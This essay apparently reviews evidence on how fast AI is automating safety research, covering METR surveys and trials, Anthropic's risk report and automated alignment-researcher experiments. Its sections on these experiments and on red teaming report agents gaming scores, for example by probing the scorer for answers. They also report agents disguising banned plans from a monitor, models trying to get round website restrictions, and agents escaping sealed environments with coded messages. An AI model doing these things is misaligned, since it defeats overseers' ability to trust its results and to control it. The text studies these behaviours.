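METR has begun to test work that calls for judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that resembles conceptual alignment work. But METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

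The January forecast ranks evaluations first partly because their tasks are short, so these results matter for its ranking. Building a test environment and deciding what is worth testing might each take a person 40 hours, and the formula would then give both the same automation date.

A forecaster could instead estimate a separate horizon for each kind of work, as METR did for using a computer by sight. This is feasible for crisp tasks, and it would add dates to the ranking that exposure scores provide. It is mostly not feasible for hard-to-supervise tasks, because a horizon is calculated from success rates, and people would mistakenly record some failures as successes. An overall safety assessment could then appear to fall within AI's horizon years before AI can do it reliably.

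## What researchers report, and what measurements of their work show

AI researchers have been forecasting the automation of their own jobs for years, and we can begin to check some of these forecasts against what has happened. Researchers can also report how much AI already helps them. Both kinds of report could help check exposure scores, but when METR timed software developers at work, it found that the developers were badly wrong about how much AI was helping them.

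### Early forecasts

In 2022, Stein-Perlman and co-authors asked 738 machine-learning researchers when AI would be technically able to do every task in several jobs, and which jobs would be hardest to automate. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was ten years for truck drivers and retail salespeople, and 80 years for the last job that AI would become able to do. Some respondents named AI researcher as one of the last jobs, along with philosopher, nurse and politician.

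These answers concern whole jobs, so they only estimate when the last task in each job will be automated. A respondent could expect AI to write most research code within five years and still put AI research last on the list. The dates also depended on how the question was worded. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, cites a later survey in which over half of researchers gave at least even odds that AI could do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but other versions of the question gave different results.

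Owen asked eight AI researchers and engineers about individual tasks. All eight expected automation over the next five years to focus on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Owen judged from their answers that writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate, while choosing research directions and analysing results would be harder. It was unclear how hard it would be to automate detailed experiment planning, large-scale engineering and organising training across many machines.

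This is close to an exposure ranking, and Owen published it in August 2024, so it can be compared with later events. The order has held up so far, in that OpenAI's coding agents still seldom did high-level planning in 2026. The interviewees predicted timing less well. The two most optimistic expected agents to run experiments from a plain-language description within five years. One pessimist called a productivity gain of 20 to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Two years later, AI was doing at least large pieces of more than 90% of the research work that Anthropic measured.

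Eight interviews therefore produced a roughly correct order of automation, which is the baseline exposure scores have to beat. The order is coarse, though, and covers AI research in general. It implies that writing the code that generates red-teaming transcripts will be automated before reading them, but not whether interpretability will be automated before scalable oversight.

### Reported speed and reported value

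Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. More than a third were academics or PhD students, and the others included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders or managers. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. It also asked three questions about how much more their work was worth with AI to themselves, their team or their managers. The medians for these value questions were only 1.4x to 2x.

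The gap probably exists because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The average speed-up for the week is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, even if the website hardly matters. Exposure scores have the same weakness, because the standard rubric measures the time saved on a task but not whether the task was worth doing.

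On one of the value questions, respondents also estimated past and future values. Their median answers were 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027.

METR has several reasons to doubt the size of these numbers. It found respondents through GitHub, conference directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. It worded two of the value questions so that they should give about the same answer, but they didn't. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It found public work by only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

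People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at start-ups reported larger gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about METR's earlier findings on overconfidence, so they may have corrected their estimates, or overcorrected them. METR leans weakly towards thinking that its staff's answers are closer to the truth, but it also suggests that they may do different kinds of work. Much of their work is evaluations. If evaluations gain less from AI than other technical work, that would count against the January 2026 forecast, which ranks evaluations first among the safety areas. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

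METR asked people how they divided their time between activities and how much they used AI for each one. It has not published a breakdown by activity, and says it lacked the capacity to analyse everything it collected. Someone with those answers could test exposure scores fairly directly by scoring each activity, then checking whether people use AI most for the highest-scoring activities and whether people who spend more of their time on those activities report larger gains.

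### What happened when METR timed developers

METR's doubts about self-reports come largely from its own randomised trial in early 2025. Fortune reported that 16 software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points on average, so they believed it had saved them around a fifth of their time.

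An error like this need not change how people rank tasks. If they overrate AI's help by the same amount on every task, the order is still right. Forecasting the order of automation depends more on whether they can tell which tasks AI helps most.

The follow-up experiment, which began in August 2025, offers a little evidence on this. METR recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

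METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that took two hours with AI and would take 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

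The missing tasks are the most important ones for testing exposure scores, because a good score should predict the largest savings on them. Without them, even an accurate score would look like a weak predictor.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data that remained. It estimated that AI cut task time by about 6% on average, and by 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Because the developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, they may have had some idea of which tasks would gain most, even though the 2025 trial had shown how badly people can misjudge the size of the gain. The evidence is weak, since both estimates are small and come from a sample that METR itself distrusts. If the result holds up, people who know specific tasks well can help to rank them,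 which a rater cannot do from a one-line description.

METR has since tried a design in which every participant gets AI, so nobody has reason to refuse. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

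METR's experiment compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it. The task also has a clear numerical target. If METR repeated the experiment with tasks from red teaming, interpretability and oversight, it could see where newer models bring the largest gains and compare the results with exposure scores.

### What staff reports have supported at Anthropic

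AI companies also use staff opinions to support safety claims. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this survey provided little evidence about the risk.

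The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", meaning a chance below 50%, so 16 people who each thought the chance was 49% would have given the same answers as 16 who thought it was zero.

Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds. One of the five never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. It also noted that the survey questions were about abilities "we don't expect to see", which might have encouraged low estimates.

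METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion anyway, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. But it thought Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. Progress might then speed up enormously without full automation. Asking whether AI can replace a whole researcher can't reveal such a speedup.

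Anthropic's safety argument also depended on an untested forecast that AI would automate AI research before research in other fields, such as biological weapons. Anthropic therefore treated AI research as an "early proxy" for those fields. METR thought the forecast was probably right but asked for an explicit argument, ideally with evidence comparing AI with human experts in each field.

By the autumn, METR had much better access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Anthropic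 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

Anthropic's staff reported a far larger effect on their own work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. On average, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, a figure METR treated as very loose evidence.

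The two figures could both be right, because faster researchers still have to wait for computers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

More computing power for training also makes models better, so doubling the overall pace of improvement requires algorithmic progress to be perhaps two to three times as fast. If computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research moves faster.

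That is close to the staff's answer of 12, but the match depends on the assumptions. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more computing power for experiments as AI made its researchers faster. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half, compared with METR's tentative estimate of 80%. Tadepalli uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power. With these exponents, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast requires labour to speed up 5.3-fold if computing power is unchanged, but only threefold if computing power doubles.

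Measures of output are also inconclusive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that this implies an uplift of more than 2x per researcher if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. Others at METR disagree. Quality is a concern because METR's *Notes* include a study in which project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

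All these figures describe a whole company or an average researcher, so they don't show whether safety teams gain as much as the teams that make models more powerful, or which safety tasks gain first.

### Measures that would test exposure scores

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures for tracking the automation of AI research and recommends that companies compare safety research with capabilities research. Five of the measures could test exposure scores, although the researchers did not design them for that purpose.

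| Measure | Possible test of exposure scores | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys by task and team | Do people report larger speed-ups on tasks with higher scores? | Misjudged speed-ups, and tasks that people no longer think of as part of their job |
| Automatic time tracking | Do people's hours fall first on tasks with higher scores? | Mental effort, thinking away from the computer, and the quality of the work |
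| Trials comparing people, AI, and people with AI | Does AI save more time, at equal quality, on tasks with higher scores? | Work that is hard to score, and differences in participants' skill |
| Later checks for defects | Did the work stay as good when AI took it over? | Errors that nobody finds |
| Surveys about high-stakes decisions | Has AI begun to shape decisions that raters thought it could not help with? | AI involvement that staff prefer to play down |

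Staff surveys are the easiest to run, but they could miss tasks that have become fully automated. Chan and colleagues point out that people may stop reporting gains on a task once they no longer consider it theirs. A survey could then show large speed-ups for partly automated tasks and none for the tasks that AI took over first.

Time tracking comes closest to measuring how much of the work people still do. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities, such as writing code, designing experiments, analysing results, prompting an AI and reviewing its output. To test a ranking of safety areas, the software would also have to record which area each project belongs to.

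The tracker would also have to count supervision as part of the task. Suppose a researcher used to spend 16 hours a week writing experiment code, and now spends four hours writing it, four prompting an agent and four reviewing the agent's work. Coding time has fallen by 75%, but the task still takes 12 hours, a saving of only 25%. The standard exposure rubric requires a saving of at least half, so a tracker that counted only coding time would appear to confirm an exposure rating that was wrong.

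Highly exposed work could look untouched by AI if people respond to faster experiments by running more of them. According to Brinsa, a researcher told METR that people at Anthropic used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. If each experiment takes a quarter of the time and a team runs four times as many, its total hours don't change. The tracker therefore needs to record hours per finished experiment as well as total hours.

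Randomised trials avoid both problems by fixing the task. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI, which could show whether people still add anything. METR's experience suggests that researchers willing to work without AI will be hard to find, though a short trial with good pay might help. Such trials would probably cover mostly crisp tasks, because the organisers have to score the results.

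Checks for defects matter most where people are poor judges of the work. Chan and colleagues propose that companies record what kind of review each AI output received, what defects it had, and when someone found them. This is fairly simple for code, but experts may disagree about what counts as a defect in a scientific paper, and problems may only surface long after publication. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors. If reviewers accepted a flawed safety assessment, the company might record a large time saving and no defects, which would look like successful automation.

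Even with good measurements, a test needs enough tasks. If the true correlation between exposure scores and later time savings were 0.3, researchers would need about 85 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If it were 0.5, they would need about 29. Epoch AI's list of just over sixty AI research tasks falls between these numbers, but many of its tasks are related, so it provides less evidence than the same number of independent tasks would. Researchers would also have to record the exposure scores, and their own guesses about the order in which tasks will be automated, before they start tracking time savings.

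## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

In 2026, Anthropic published two experiments that tested how much progress AI agents make when they do alignment research themselves. It calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs) because they propose, run and analyse experiments with little human direction. Both experiments used outcome-gradable problems, meaning research problems where a program can score success.

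### Supervising a strong model with a weak one

Wen, Qiu and colleagues described the first experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* in April 2026. It addressed weak-to-strong supervision, a problem from scalable oversight. If AI systems become more capable than people, people will have to train systems that know more than they do. Researchers can imitate this with two models. A small "teacher" model labels a set of examples, many of them incorrectly, and a larger "student" model learns from those labels. The goal is a training method that makes the student much better than its teacher.

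In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's performance with the method − teacher's performance) ÷ (student's performance with correct labels − teacher's performance)

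Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% with only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AARs running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each in an isolated computing environment, and shared their findings and code. After five days and 800 agent-hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

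The agents had some advantages in this comparison. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they had about 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned known methods, whereas the agents could invent new ones. Still, the difference in PGR is large, and some of the agents' methods did more than adjust old ones. One, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the teacher's labels as unreliable evidence. It prompts the untrained student to judge each pair of replies in several wordings, and uses the answers to estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong. It then trains the student on corrected labels and uses the trained student's judgments to correct the labels again.

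A small amount of human guidance improved the agents' results considerably. Each of the nine agents had received a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). A second team of nine agents without starting points soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a PGR of almost three times the human baseline, or a little below 0.7.

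More detailed guidance seemed to hurt the agents' performance. In development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow of planning, coding and testing, because they could no longer run a small experiment to check an idea before committing to it. They also did much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale.

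The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 for judging maths answers and 0.47 for judging code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's judgements, which were much less accurate for code.

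Wen and colleagues applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training systems, and found no clear benefit. Performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise. According to Anthropic's summary, this was the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical account it was the one with a PGR of 0.78, so the best method may never have been tested in production. Wen and colleagues suspect that the test failed because they elicited the model's opinions too crudely. But they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

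### How the agents gamed the score

The agents found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. In the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which is a sensible way to check code but doesn't show how to learn from a weak teacher.

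Some agents extracted correct answers from the scoring system. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and received a PGR score each time, so they could change only one answer and see whether the score rose. They did this for the five test questions they were least sure about. Other agents trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and used it to train the next generation.

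The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions and still cheated.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The 0.97 is probably still too high, because even the agents that didn't cheat chose between methods by how they scored on the test questions. The results on maths and coding are better evidence of what the methods can do. The highest of these was 0.94, and in at least one case the method did harm.

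Another experiment suggests that the amount of gaming depends on the agent as well as the score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) compares two coding agents on a task involving recordings of Quran recitation. One memorised between 19 and 41 of the evaluation answers in each run, while the other kept its solutions simple without being asked. Yet the core of the first agent's method transferred better to data that neither agent had seen. The same agent can therefore make real progress and game the score, and researchers can't tell the two apart from the score alone.

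### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, came out in August 2026 and covered a wider range of problems. The agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
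- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a measure of a goal instead of pursuing the goal
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and wrote up relevant methods as recipes. Five AARs running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before it had any results. A monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and followed the rules, which banned using benchmark data or training on a stronger model's output. The AAR then trained the target model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it.

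Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (perfect score − score before training)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* fractions. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 20% on a third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is about 50%. If it makes no progress on the third, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't get a high score by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the others.

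According to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks were quite different from the others. The one for prompt injection, for example, tested a model that was using tools. The methods also worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. Automated audits with a tool called Petri showed improvements for almost every failure and conversation length.

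These results are better evidence of real progress than the 0.97 in the first experiment, because the agents could not tune their methods to the unseen benchmark or to Petri. However, the improvement did not generalise when agents optimised only one benchmark.

The methods probably also made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The instruction-following score fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, though each drop was within the margin of error. If the methods had no real effect on instruction-following and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The tests were not independent, because they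 shared prompts and some models, but ten falls out of ten are still hard to dismiss as chance.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. This task is closer to what alignment researchers at AI companies do. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, the agent was optimising for the same audit that supplied the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of agent work can replace a company's alignment training.

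This experiment was harder to game than the first because the agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not extract answers one at a time. A second monitor read all 1,601 runs afterwards, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. In 26 runs, the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, agents built training data to imitate a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor. Only one cheating run reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none produced a method reported in the study.

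The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because that figure includes only the cases the monitor detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, since Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The first version of the study claimed in its title that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

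### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. The team then implemented each idea and used it to train the target model three times. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

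The people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, which was probably their biggest disadvantage. An agent that closed most of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third would see this on the leaderboard and could fix it in the next round. A person with the same idea was left with a zero, because the score was a geometric mean across the benchmarks. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

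The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of many is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best score would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true score. Luck raised the human results much less, because there were only about four human ideas per failure and Chen and colleagues averaged each idea's score over three training runs.

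For deception, the size of the agents' lead over humans depends heavily on which results are compared. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap in one run and an average of 85% over several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20%. This compares the best of many attempts with an average attempt. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which implies that the human proposal closed roughly 60 to 70% of the gap. Both used the same basic approach, training the model to answer under pressure as it does in a neutral setting.

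The time the agents took to beat the best human idea roughly indicates how good their individual ideas were. If they tried 150 methods at a steady rate over 48 hours, they tried about 20 in the 6.4 hours it took to beat that idea. On this estimate, an experienced researcher's best guess is about as good as the best of 20 attempts by agents that can see their scores. A fairer test would compare the agents' first proposals with the human ones, or let people iterate too.

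Agents may still be cheaper. Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour, so an idea that took eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, plus GPU costs. For roughly the price of one human idea, a company could get 150 tested methods, if someone had already built the tests.

The best attempt is also weak evidence of how a typical one will go. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long AI research tasks, found that the agents did not consistently reproduce their best behaviour and that genuine innovation was rare. This matters much less when a program can easily score every attempt and discard the failures than it would if a person had to read 150 papers to find the good one.

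No independent replication of either Anthropic experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although the code for both is public. *Athanor* (2026) provides the closest support. It describes a team of agents that turned a raw language model into a general assistant about as good as the developer's own release, a result confirmed by tests the agents had not used. This shows that another group's agents can also improve a model's training over many rounds when they have a score to follow, though the work was not alignment research.

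### What people still did

The two experiments divided the work between people and agents in much the same way:

| Task | April experiment | August experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People |
| Building and validating the tests | People | People |
| Suggesting where to start | People, in vague terms | Agents |
| Surveying earlier work | People supplied existing methods | Agents |
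| Proposing methods, writing code and running experiments | Agents | Agents |
| Checking for cheating | People | Agents, under rules set by people |
| Judging what the results mean | People | People, with help from agents |

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described proposing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the April experiment. By August, the agents no longer seemed to need people for that either. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and found similar results. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

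Human ideas may still have helped. Every run began with the literature review, which consisted largely of them. When the review was removed, agents working on sycophancy closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. The agents also stayed close to what they had read. Nearly all (98%) of their methods for reducing sycophancy used one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

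The lack of novelty may be partly a habit. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy (human ideas scored 36) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking (human ideas scored 41). In the Petri audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that agents working on a broader range of machine-learning questions also produced few new ideas, but were reliable at checking results when they could run the code.

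Clark's description also leaves out the substantial effort Wen and colleagues put into building the tests. In the coding data, for example, they balanced right and wrong answers at every level of difficulty so that a model could not use difficulty alone to guess which answers were right. Even so, the agents found so many shortcuts in the maths and coding tasks that the researchers used only the chat task for developing methods.

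In the August experiment, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses for every benchmark they considered. They checked that the labels were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others, and that it provoked the intended behaviour and not just confusion. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, this comes to 2,000 to 3,000 items.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. When considering automation, he groups benchmark design with conceptual work, and he can easily imagine AI taking over the rest of empirical research first. Both experiments fit this view, which is some evidence against the January 2026 forecast that evaluations will speed up first.

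*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) provides more direct evidence by examining how people and agents create benchmarks together. People still played a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. Agents can game tests in ways nobody predicted, but current ones were not good enough at finding hacks in research work, which is necessary to make tests trustworthy.

These tasks limit how much faster a whole project can go. If they take a fifth of its time, it can go at most five times faster. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and trying ideas to designing evaluations. They spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them, but they expect checking to become harder if agents optimise only for results and start to produce methods that people can't follow.

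The experiments also complicate the usual expectation that AI will automate coding first and ideas later. Here the agents did both, as long as a program could score the result. An exposure rating for "generating hypotheses" would combine two different activities, finding a method that raises a known score and deciding what is worth scoring. Only the first was automated → 

### Problems without a score

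## What has been automated in evaluations, red teaming, interpretability and theory

Anthropic's agents worked on problems that a program could score, but most safety research can't be scored this way. The evidence about automation in that research is patchier, consisting of published tools, a few studies of agents at particular tasks, and a run of mathematical proofs in the autumn of 2026. None of it measures how many hours of human work AI has saved, but it shows roughly which tasks AI now does alone, which it does under direction and which people still do. That is enough for a first check on the rankings of areas.

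### Evaluations

Running the tests is the most automated part of evaluation work. With Petri, the audit tool that Anthropic used in its August experiment, a researcher only has to supply a scenario. With Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, the researcher describes a behaviour, such as flattering the user, and the tool generates, runs and scores the scenarios.

Transluce, a group that studies how AI models behave, wants to automate more of this work by training specialised models. It intends them to be superhuman at testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. If this works, an evaluator could ask a specialised model a question instead of building a new test. So far this is an aim, and someone would still have to think of the question.

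People still do most of the work of deciding what to measure, though perhaps not for much longer. METR's staff did not find the evaluations designed by earlier models useful, and they rate the newest models as borderline. In May, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated* ranked evaluations sixth of its ten areas because it predicted that design would be the hardest part to automate, given that models are weak at producing new ideas.

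People also still judge whether a test is valid, meaning that its score tracks the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Suppose a deception test flags 10 of every 100 transcripts, but in five of those the model was only confused. Training that removed the confusion but not the deception could then cut the score from 10% to 5%, and a program would record this as progress on deception. Someone has to read the transcripts and tell deception from confusion to catch the mistake. This is why Chen and colleagues had people read thousands of test items before any agent started work.

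Automated test runs can also go wrong in ways that don't show in the score. In October 2026, a volunteer blog hosted by Transluce reported that several models had tried to get round website restrictions during public benchmark runs, though nobody has established that any attempt succeeded. Scores from such runs might partly measure how persistently a model looks for answers online.

### Red teaming

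Automated red teaming works best when people have already defined what counts as a successful attack. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes an exercise in which OpenAI had its own agents attack the company's internal controls. The agents found several escapes and weaknesses. In one test, OpenAI placed agents in separate sealed environments and asked them to pass made-up secrets to each other, which its systems were supposed to prevent. The agents found a way to do it and agreed on a code for the messages.

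People chose the barrier, planted the secrets and defined success, and the agents came up with the attacks. Success was easy to verify because the secret either arrived or didn't. A rater who classed "think of a new attack" as creative, and therefore among the last tasks AI would take over, would have been wrong here. The account doesn't include how many attempts failed or how long a human team would have needed, so we can't tell from it how much faster red teaming has become.

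More attempts also can't show how a model responds to kinds of attack that an agent doesn't try. If the model fails on a fraction *r* of the attempts that the agent tends to make, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on *r* of about 3/*n*, so after 10,000 attempts without a failure, a tester could be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of such attempts. The limit doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. Automation makes it easy to increase *n* but may not widen the range of attacks tried.

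RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, argues that testing and red teaming find failures but cannot establish that important classes of problem are absent. RESI has an interest in this conclusion because it wants funders to support safety by design. Still, the argument seems right, and it implies that people (or something better than present agents) must decide which kinds of attack matter and when to stop looking. Someone must also review the cases where it isn't obvious whether a model misbehaved.

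### Interpretability

Labelling neurons was one of the first interpretability tasks that researchers automated. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model. They scored each explanation by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, but the vast majority scored poorly. AI did the whole task long before it could do it well, and at a scale no human team would have attempted, so a log of who does what would list the task as fully automated in 2023.

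Agents now run whole interpretability experiments. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field a "dream problem" for research agents. The experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can test many causal claims by switching off part of the model and seeing whether its behaviour changes. By November 2025, ordinary coding agents could, when told to, search a model for the circuit (the group of internal components) that produces a behaviour. Tan thought the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them.

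This is because the agents made mistakes that a reader of the written report would not notice. Tan found agents that claimed to have switched off parts of a model when their code contained no such step. One agent "validated" its result by checking that an item appeared in a list the agent had supplied.

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, an agent built to find such mistakes. It reads a project's plan, report, code and data, then fills in a yes-or-no checklist on whether the claims match the evidence, whether a rerun gives the same results, and whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. The team, which includes Tan, tried it on 30 projects: ten in which agents replicated published work, ten in which agents tackled open questions, and ten written by people.

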